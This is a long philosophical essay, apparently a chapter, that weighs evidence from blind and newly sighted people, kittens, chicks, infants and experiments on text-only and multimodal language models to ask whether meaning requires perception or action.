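Nobody has raised a child on text alone, so Chalmers's pure thinker/talker has no human counterpart. Researchers can only study people and animals that lack a particular sense, or that have had less opportunity than usual to move or interact with others. All of them have other senses and some means of acting. Someone born blind, for example, can hear, touch things and walk around. If blind people understand something without sight, that shows sight isn't necessary for people who have their other senses and can act, but not that a system with no senses could understand it.

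### Colour names without colour vision

John Locke thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but believe that "yellow" described how they feel to the touch (Kim, Elli and Bedny, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, 2019). Marmor tested how much blind people know about colours in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (1978). Of the 48 college students in the study, 16 had been totally blind since infancy, 16 had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked 36 pairs of colour names from most to least similar. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, to place the names on a plane so that names judged similar lay close together.

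In all three groups the colour names formed a circle, in roughly the order of the spectrum. The circle for students blind since infancy differed mainly in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet. A circle accounted for only 44 percent of the variance in their rankings, against 72 percent for students who lost their sight later and 79 percent for sighted students. It accounted for more than half the variance in every sighted student's rankings, but did so for only 7 of the 16 students blind since infancy. Ten of those 16 said they hadn't thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel, and their rankings produced as good a circle as those of the students who had. They had learned what they knew about colour largely from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and about how to dress.

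Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had already got a different result from six adults blind from birth, whose rankings grouped colours into warm and cool but showed little else. Marmor suggested that six people might be too few to show the range of what blind people know. Shepard and Cooper published their work in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), reporting that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. The results of the two studies therefore differ on how precise this knowledge is, but in both, blind people knew something about how colours are related.

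Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants produced the full colour circle when they ranked colour *names*, but the circle collapsed along the line from red to green when they ranked the colours themselves. They had evidently learned relations between colours that they couldn't see. One participant had working rods but no working cones and therefore saw no colours at all, which is much the same position as Mary's in her black and white room. This participant also came close to the normal ranking of the names.

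These results weaken the claim that people need sensory contact with colours to learn how colours are related. Text-trained models recover some of the same structure. Marmor thought that blind students learn how colour names relate to one another but not which things they apply to, so a student who suddenly gained sight couldn't point to something red. A critic of text-trained models could use the same distinction. Marmor is probably right about the student, but that doesn't show that the student's word "red" fails to refer, because Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't pick one out.

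### What blind people know about animals

People can perceive shape and texture through touch or hearing, but not colour. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge by asking 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people about animals. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table shows how well the sortings correlated, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last row is an index of how easily sighted people could describe their piles, which is higher when they used few words and chose the same ones.

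| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Individual sighted people with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Individual blind people with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. They should have done best on it if they had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The errors fit this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 percent said the same of elephants, as one might expect of a land mammal. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 63 percent of blind participants chose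 the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference sometimes led to more accurate answers than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55 percent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 percent of sighted participants.

Someone who has never seen or touched a hippo can be wrong about hippos, just as Mary has a false belief about lemons. This counts against the strictest version of the appeal to causal contact.

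Evidence from blind people is weaker against the claim that meaning requires *some* sensory contact. Locke argued that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, because they have felt other shapes, but couldn't learn its colour. Kim and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out this explanation of their results. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* compares a text-only model's knowledge with a blind person's knowledge of animals. If Locke is right, the comparison leaves out the most important part, which is that a blind person who reads that an elephant has a long trunk has held long things.

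Colour is a better test, because blind people can't learn it by touch. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues compared people's knowledge of particular colours with their understanding of how colour works. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that only about half the blind participants in this line of work called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas all the sighted ones did. But both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, since a stop sign's colour has a purpose. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that blind people also made much the same inferences as sighted people about completely new objects. The blind participants knew fewer facts about colours but understood why things have the colours they do, unlike Locke's blind man, who could repeat such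 facts without understanding them.

Hauptman and colleagues ran a similar test on 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4. They asked how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book, which is meant to be colourful, and an instruction manual, which isn't. Blind individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

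This is one of the few experiments to give a text-only model and blind people the same task, and the model did fairly well without any of a blind person's other senses. However, it may have reached similar estimates in a different way. GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read, and Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasons about an object's purpose or relies on remembered descriptions. The model's own explanations don't help settle this, since it justified one estimate by referring to the manuals it had "seen".

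Other recent work finds that blind and sighted people differ in how they use what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a preregistered experiment in which blind and sighted people had to convey words by silent gesture. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted participants for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people handle. Experience therefore seems to affect which features of a thing come readily to mind, which gives some support to the weak form of concept empiricism.

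### Matching sight to touch

In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognize them by sight as soon as they could see. Both men thought not. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha leads Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India. In 2011 his team reported a test on five patients aged 8 to 17, none of whom could see shapes before surgery. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, each examined a block and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 percent of the time when they felt both the block and the pair, and 92 percent when they saw both. When they felt the block but could only look at the pair, they were right 58 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

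Three of the patients took the test again with new blocks, two within about a week and the third after several months. They now scored around 80 percent, without any special training. The team concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no, but that people quickly learn the connection between touch and sight.

Philosophers and psychologists have questioned the first half of this conclusion. The blocks had complicated shapes, and people who have just gained sight may not see three-dimensional shapes well. A patient could tell two blocks apart by sight from a corner or an edge without seeing the whole shape they had felt. If so, the low score reflects poor vision rather than a missing link between sight and touch.

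Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each boy matched what he saw to what he had felt in 9 of 10 trials. Someone guessing would do that well about 1 percent of the time. This fits the finding that people learn the match within days. It doesn't show whether the boys could make the match when they first saw, because nobody tested them earlier and both could detect at least a moving hand before the operation.

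Chicks allow a cleaner test, because their vision works at hatching and a day in darkness doesn't damage it. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in complete darkness and kept each one there for about a day with wooden cubes, either all smooth or all studded with metal bolts. They then put each chick in a lit arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh. Chicks usually approach familiar objects. Those raised with smooth cubes spent 61 percent of their choice time near the smooth one, compared with 45 percent for those raised with bumpy cubes, and the difference appeared within the first minute. The team tested 103 chicks but excluded 31 that never went near either cube. The effect is modest and concerns smooth and bumpy surfaces rather than cubes and spheres, but the chicks had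 never seen anything before the test, so they can't have learned what a bumpy surface looks like.

The Project Prakash patients could tell the block from other blocks by sight, but they didn't recognize it as the one they had felt. If the sceptics are wrong about these patients, perceiving an object through a new sense isn't enough to connect it with what one already knows about it. Critics should therefore be cautious about assuming that a language model given a camera would immediately recognize what its words are about. The chicks made the connection at first sight, which suggests that they inherited it. Neither experiment shows whether someone who had never felt or seen anything could make a connection like this from words.

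### The kitten in the gondola

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether animals have to move to learn to see. They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in darkness until they were two or three months old. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped cylinder in a harness attached to a central pivot. The other rode in a small gondola on the opposite side, and bars and chains made the gondola copy the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

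After about ten days on average, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, as normal kittens do, but the carried kittens didn't. Held and Hein also placed each kitten on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep drop on the other. The walking kittens chose the shallow side every time, while the carried kittens chose more or less at random.

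In 1970 Hein, Held and a colleague used a single kitten for both conditions, to address the possibility that the carried kittens had simply been bored or unwell. They covered one eye while the kitten moved freely and the other while it could not control its movement. Afterwards, the kitten could guide its paws with the eye it had used while moving freely, but not with the other.

The carried kittens may have been able to see depth. Every test required them to act on what they saw, which they had had little practice doing. Their pupils reacted normally and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running around in a lit room, they passed the tests they had failed. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that didn't walk around in the light could still learn to avoid a drop if they had something interesting to watch. On that account, the carried kittens lacked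 a reason to pay attention, and walking is only one way to provide it.

The experiment is good evidence that acting helps an animal learn to use its vision, but much weaker evidence that visual states have no content without action. A carried kitten could turn its head and move its legs inside the gondola, and it had spent months feeling its way around in the dark, so it was never purely passive.

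A carried kitten also had less to learn from than the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an expert's records. The kitten experienced the results of its partner's steps but not the signals that moved its partner's legs. Text is more like the expert's records because it often includes the action as well as the result.

### Seeing with the skin

In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that turned images into touch. A television camera drove a square grid of 400 vibrating points in the back of a dental chair, so that a person sitting in the chair felt a crude picture on their back. With practice, six blind people learned to use it to recognize common objects, such as a telephone or a cup.

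Users felt vibrations on their skin when the camera stayed still or somebody else moved it, but they began to report objects in front of them when they aimed it themselves. Once, an experimenter moved the zoom lens without warning, which made the image expand. The user threw up his arms and leaned backwards, as if something were coming at him from the front, although the vibrations were on his back.

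If these reports are accurate, they support the appeal to action better than the evidence from kittens does, because they bear on whether a state is about the object or the signal. In the reports, the same stimulation could seem to be a pattern on the skin or a cup on a table, depending on who controlled the camera. O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory predicts this difference.

But the reports came from a few trained people who knew what the device did, and later experiments with untrained people gave weaker results. In 1986 William Epstein and colleagues, including Bach-y-Rita, tested people who didn't know where the vibrations came from. The participants noticed that the vibrations depended on their own movements, but they rarely concluded that an object in front of them was causing the vibrations. In 2005 Malika Auvray and colleagues gave 60 people a device that turned images from a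 head-mounted camera into sound, again without explaining it. These participants also noticed a link between the sounds and their movements more often than they inferred a surrounding space or an object in it.

So control over the signal doesn't reliably lead people to an object, at least not within a short session. Being told that there is a camera, and what it points at, may partly explain why the device's users succeed. They also had a lifetime of experience reaching for objects before they used it. Their success supports the parity reply by showing that an unfamiliar signal can come to present familiar things, but it doesn't show that movement could have given them the idea of an external object in the first place.

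### Understanding actions one can't perform

Some psychologists think people need to covertly simulate other people's actions to understand them quickly and accurately. When you watch someone pick up a beaker, for example, your brain would partly rehearse the movement with your own hand. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. None had ever been able to move a hand in the normal way, so they couldn't rehearse the movements they were watching. They still recognized, anticipated and remembered other people's hand and arm actions as efficiently as participants with typical bodies.

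Vannuscorps, Caramazza and another colleague later extended this to faces in a 2020 study of 11 people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth. Several recognized facial expressions as well as people without the syndrome. Others did worse, but the syndrome often affects vision too, so the paralysis may not be the cause. If a few people can recognize a smile normally without ever having smiled, simulating a smile can't be necessary for recognizing one.

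Although the samples are small, this is strong evidence against the claim that a matching body is required, but it doesn't show that no body is needed. The five people without typical arms had legs, and people in this situation often learn to do with their feet what others do with their hands. They knew what it is to want a cup and go and get it. A critic can therefore accept this evidence and still require a body of some kind.

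### Infants who learn from a live speaker

Bender and Koller used work by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl to argue that even children don't learn a language merely by being exposed to it. In 2003 Kuhl and two colleagues studied American infants at nine months, an age when babies get worse at telling apart the sounds of languages they don't hear. Sixteen infants spent 12 sessions of about 25 minutes with native speakers of Mandarin, who read to them and played with toys. Another 16 had similar sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that sound alike to English speakers. They did this about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan, and much better than the English group.

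The team then played other infants recordings of the same speakers and material in Mandarin, either with video that showed the speakers' faces or with sound alone. These infants showed no measurable learning.

This result counts against the view that text-only models mainly lack sights and sounds, since the infants had both. It supports the view that the models need interaction with other people. But the experiment tested whether infants can tell sounds apart, not whether they know what any word means. The recordings also contained the information that the infants failed to learn. Speech recognition software learns to distinguish consonants from recordings without live interaction. The infants therefore probably needed a live partner to hold their attention, and there is no obvious reason to expect a neural network to need one.

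Later experiments make the requirement look less strict. In 2018 Kuhl and two colleagues let infants play Mandarin videos by touching a screen, either alone or with another baby. Brain recordings showed signs of learning in the infants who had company, although the other baby knew no Mandarin. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 toddlers aged two to two and a half. The toddlers learned from a person in the room and from a person on a video call who responded to what they did, but not from a video of someone talking to another child.

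This makes the appeal to social interaction similar to the appeal to action, because both require behaviour to affect what the learner receives. A finished corpus doesn't change in response to what the model does, so pre-training resembles the video of someone talking to another child. A conversation with a user resembles the call, but the toddlers learned a new verb from the call, while a model's weights usually stay the same during a conversation.

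## What text-trained models recover, and what sensors add

Unlike a blind or deaf person, a text-only model has no senses at all. If perception supplies something that text doesn't, text-only models should lack it, and models with cameras or microphones should have it.

### Colour words and compass directions

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared those similarities with the vectors of colour words in three text-only models. They used data in which 51 English speakers had each named 330 standard colour chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The team gave each of the 18 most common colour words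 the average position of the chips that people called by that name. To get a vector for each word, they put it into 366 simple sentences, such as "I have a red skirt", and averaged each model's vectors for it.

Words with similar vectors tended to name similar colours. The team measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT reached 0.24, which means the vectors and the colour space agree on about 62 percent of comparisons, such as whether red is closer to orange or to green. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50 percent. When the team shuffled the colours' positions, the correlation was no longer significant.

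So the match is real but loose, and it doesn't require a language model. The context-free fastText vectors reached 0.23, and simple counts of which words occur within three words of a colour term reached 0.17.

The team also fitted a linear map from the vectors to the chips' positions. This seemed to work much better, but it could have done so even if the vectors contained no colour structure. The same 18 words labelled the chips used for fitting and for testing, so the map could succeed by learning a separate position for each word. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than a control with shuffled positions, compared with 70 to 72 points for simple word counts.

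In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a text-only model could use such structure. They left GPT-3's weights unchanged and gave it examples in the prompt. In one task, the examples were small grids of 0s containing a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1. They covered only some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model then had to label grids in which the 1 lay to the south or west. For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. The examples included six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red, and the model was tested on colours outside that region, such as navy blue.

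Since many web pages list colour codes, GPT-3 might have memorized the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the compass and the colour space, so that every term had a new location but kept its relations to the others. For words such as "left" and "right", they swapped the pair. They also made a scrambled version by assigning the terms to locations at random. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3's top answers that were correct for terms missing from the prompt.

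| Terms | True locations | Rotated or swapped | Scrambled | Random choice among the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Eight compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| 367 colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

These scores are modest, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated versions as in the true one, and much worse in the scrambled one. The colours it named were also, on average, closer to the right one than colour names picked at random (96 units away in RGB space, compared with 175). Four smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance on directions.

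The rotated versions rule out simple recall. GPT-3 accepted whichever direction the examples called north. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and tells you it is north, so you conclude that south is to the west. The training text supplied the relations among the directions, but the examples in the prompt had to connect them to the grid.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts both studies as evidence for grounding through text alone, but it also lists failures. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and only 13 percent when it was improbable. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. A model can evidently learn the right relations and still give an answer based more on what people usually write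 than on those relations.

### From matching structures to reference

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who worked on the colour study, thinks models can learn more than this from structure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports his argument that a model can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because patterns in how concepts occur together are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and images.

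Søgaard imagines a radio that receives talk programmes and has a single-pixel camera. It learns how colour words are related from the programmes and how colours are related from the camera. If the two arrangements have the same shape, the radio can align them and match each word to its colour, even though nobody has ever shown it which colour a word names. Søgaard notes that this would fail if the colour words were all equally far apart, because every pairing would then fit.

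Less extreme symmetries also leave more than one way to match words to the world. Suppose we know only how the four main compass directions lie relative to one another. Their points form a square, which we can rotate into four positions and also flip over, so we can match the four words to the four points in eight ways without changing any distance. If someone shows us which way is north, two ways remain, because east and west could still trade places. Showing us east as well leaves only one. This is why the prompts in Patel and Pavlick's experiment had to contain examples.

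Søgaard could reply that text contains much more information about directions than how they lie relative to one another, such as the fact that the sun rises in the east. Facts like this break the symmetry only for a system that can find a sunrise in its other data, and a grid of 0s doesn't contain one.

Real structures also match only approximately. There are 18! ways to pair 18 words with 18 colours, or about 6.4 quadrillion. Even if only one wrong pairing in a million matched as well as the right one, more than six billion candidates would remain. More words and more kinds of relation would help narrow them down. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, which found a broad correspondence between 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images. In a separate experiment, Søgaard used a few known pairs of images and words to fit a map from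 an image model to BERT. For 68 percent of new images, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059. That is far better than chance, but the map relied on the known pairs, just as GPT-3 relied on examples.

Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine reference, because several networks of physical properties could share the same structure. This is a milder form of Newman's objection, because it concerns particular relations, such as similarity. A unique match would answer it, but the radio needs both its arrangements to find the match, and a text-only model has only the one it learned from words. Søgaard's argument is therefore better support for the claim that a model could quickly connect its words with things once it had a camera than for the claim that its words already refer. If they do already refer, it is more likely because of their history among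 speakers.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Nobody can say exactly what an ideal reader of ordinary text should believe about the world behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks on sequences from processes they had designed. Each process moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at every step.

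One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1). An observer who starts watching at a random moment gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a coin toss that came up 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that the coin toss comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, it can't be the fixed 0, so it was the coin toss and the next symbol must be 0.

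The general rule for these updates is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and η′ lists them after the observer has seen the symbol *x*. The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. Dividing by η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**, the total probability of seeing *x*, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

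The best belief anyone could have about the hidden state depends only on the symbols so far, the starting probabilities and the rules of the process, so it is a function of the input. This is a problem for the input-function objection, because a state can be a function of the input and still meet every standard for a belief about something hidden. If such a state lacks content, it must be for some reason other than being a function of the input.

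Shai and colleagues trained their networks only to predict the next symbol. For a process with three hidden states, they plotted the possible beliefs about the current state as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points form a fractal, and a linear probe recovered the same fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when the team fitted the probe on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

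Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it. Some of these imply the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The trained network distinguished these beliefs, which it wouldn't need to do if it represented only the next symbol. Distances between its internal states matched the distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31).

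This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce internal states that track the process generating a sequence. But such states can only capture distinctions that affect the sequence. If we split one hidden state of the process into two that behave identically, the output stays the same, so no network trained on it could learn to tell the two apart. The processes were also tiny and had no authors, so the experiment can't show whether a network trained on ordinary text tracks the facts or the writers' beliefs.

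### Asking a text-only model to see

Text-only models may hold more information about sights and sounds than their vectors for single words suggest. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text. In some prompts they told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, and in others to imagine hearing it. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over those tokens.

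They compared the results with those of a network trained only on images, which processed the captioned pictures. For each caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar vectors in the language model. Then they counted how many of those captions' pictures were also among the ten most similar to the original caption's picture in the image model. A similar comparison used recordings and a network trained only on sounds.

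Telling the largest Qwen3 model to see increased its overlap with the image model and reduced its overlap with the sound model, while telling it to hear did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried rice dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods.

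This effect depended on the words the model wrote. The instructions didn't help when the team used only the vectors for the prompt, before the model had written anything. Removing the sensory words from the continuation reduced the overlap, and so did adding ten random visual words to a caption. The instruction to see also slightly raised a model's score on questions about pictures it knew only from captions, from 64.8 to 67.1 percent.

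"Perceive" is too strong a word for this, because the instruction contains no information about any particular photograph. The model can draw only on the caption and its training. If the caption doesn't mention that the plate is chipped, no instruction will reveal it. The result shows that text-only models have learned a good deal about how things of a given *kind* usually look and sound. But a match between two networks, like the match between language models and brain scans, doesn't show what either network represents.

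### Rating the senses

Researchers can also look for gaps by asking models how strongly words relate to each sense. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) used 3,611 English words that people had rated from 0 to 5 for sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of one's own body. Four OpenAI models received the same instructions as the people and rated every word ten times. GPT-4o's ratings for "teatime" averaged 4.4 for taste and 1.8 for hearing.

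GPT-4's and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with people's, much more so than those of two smaller models. They also made characteristic errors, such as giving words high ratings for too many senses or relying on loose associations. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as text and images, yet its ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

That is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that more sensors automatically bring a model closer to human meaning. GPT-4 already accepted images, so neither of the larger models was text-only, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how they differ in size or training. The ratings also concern what people say about their senses, and text is a good source for that. Still, Wang and colleagues report a 2025 study by Xu and others in which text-only models matched human ratings best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and worst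 on features related to them.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review from September 2026, text-only models recover the relational structure of a world, including board positions, the locations of places and human-like concepts of objects. They also recover the boundaries of human categories, but they lose fine distinctions and lack perceptual content. The review argues that only senses can provide that content, and that much about physical causes has to be learned through perception and interaction.

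This list mixes two kinds of gap. The first is missing information about fine distinctions and physical causes, at least some of which more detailed text could supply. The second is "perceptual content", if that means what red looks like. No amount of text would supply that, but a camera might not either.

### What happens with a camera

A network can learn from camera recordings which things words apply to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Scientific American, one part of the network processed the images, another processed the words in written form, and training mapped both into a shared space. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, but it learned many of the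 links between words and objects in the child's daily life.

This is a small, real version of the implants that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined. The network learned the links without moving the camera or requesting anything. But its data came from a child who had chosen where to look, and adults probably often talked about what had caught the child's attention.

Cameras also help with tasks that need exact positions. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested a system in which a language model controls a robot arm. In the best-equipped condition, the system succeeded 82.8 percent of the time with all its cameras. With only the wrist camera it still succeeded 80 percent of the time, partly because it pulled the arm back to see more of the scene. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, weaker models almost never succeeded. Their conclusion that text can't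 replace images is convincing for ordinary descriptions, which don't give the position of a cup's edge to the nearest millimetre. But that conclusion is about how much the descriptions leave out, and it would apply equally to a person steering the arm from another room by reading them.

However, a model that receives images doesn't necessarily rely on them. The September 2026 review describes an experiment in which six models had to say where a marker lay on a ruler. They saw a picture, which the researchers blurred to varying degrees, and read a sentence giving a range of positions. An ideal observer would rely more on the picture when it is sharp and the sentence is vague. All six models adjusted in this direction, but by only 11 to 82 percent of the ideal amount. Between 39 and 78 percent of their answers repeated the midpoint of the range.

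Models that process sound can have the same problem. The review cites a test in which the voice contradicts the words, as when a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models gave the answer that matched the voice 6 to 31 percent of the time and the answer that matched the words 64 percent of the time. But when the researchers showed six models photographs in which they had recoloured objects, such as a purple banana, the models named the colour in the picture 64 to 79 percent of the time.

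Words can interfere with people's perception too. In the original Stroop experiment, naming the ink colours of 100 items took 63 seconds for plain squares and 110 seconds for words that named other colours. But if a model's answer would have been the same without the picture, the picture can't give that answer its meaning. Critics who think images provide grounding need to check that a model uses the images.

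### What a photograph has that a sentence lacks

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a successful objection to text-only models might not apply to models that also process images. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, process images and words in a single network, which represents a picture of a cat and the word "cat" as vectors in the same space. These models have basically the same architecture as text-only ones. If images ground them, then text-only models lacked a kind of input rather than a different architecture, and developers have since provided that input.

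This is a fair warning against drawing conclusions about AI in general from text-only models. But it doesn't answer the objection to the models in the beaker experiment, and it assumes that images provide grounding. Someone who objects that language models only compute functions of their input can't easily accept that assumption, because whatever a model computes from a photograph is also a function of its input. Searle is at least consistent, because he treats camera input as just more symbols. A critic who accepts photographs but not sentences has to explain how they differ.

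The most obvious thing sensors might add is detail, but this is a difference of degree. The September 2026 review estimates that a word takes up a few bytes and a photograph a few hundred thousand. It also cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has received about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest text collections contain. But engineers can now compress a picture to a caption and a little extra data, at 0.003 bits per pixel, and generate a realistic version from it. A picture with a million pixels then takes up about 375 bytes, roughly as much as a short paragraph. If meaning depended on the amount of detail, a photograph would lose its meaning when it was blurry enough, and a description would gain some when it was long enough.

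Resemblance does not fully separate images from text. The parts of a photograph are arranged like the parts of the scene, whereas the word "beaker" looks nothing like a beaker. But the grids in Patel and Pavlick's experiment are made entirely of text, and they also use a character's position to show where something is.

The best candidate for a relevant difference between a photograph and a written report is how each is produced. If the second beaker is full, a camera will record a full beaker even if the photographer believes it is empty. A written report depends on the writer's beliefs, so it repeats the writer's mistakes. This difference explains why photographs make better evidence than testimony, and it would also answer the worry that a model's states are only about what writers believe.

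But this difference isn't the same as the difference between images and text. If the beaker sits on a scale that prints "beaker 2: 0 grams" whenever it is empty, the printed line is text that nobody's belief affected. The same is true of many of the messages that tool-using models receive from a computer. A photograph of a handwritten label that reads "empty" gives the model pixels, but they show only what the label's writer believed about the beaker's contents.
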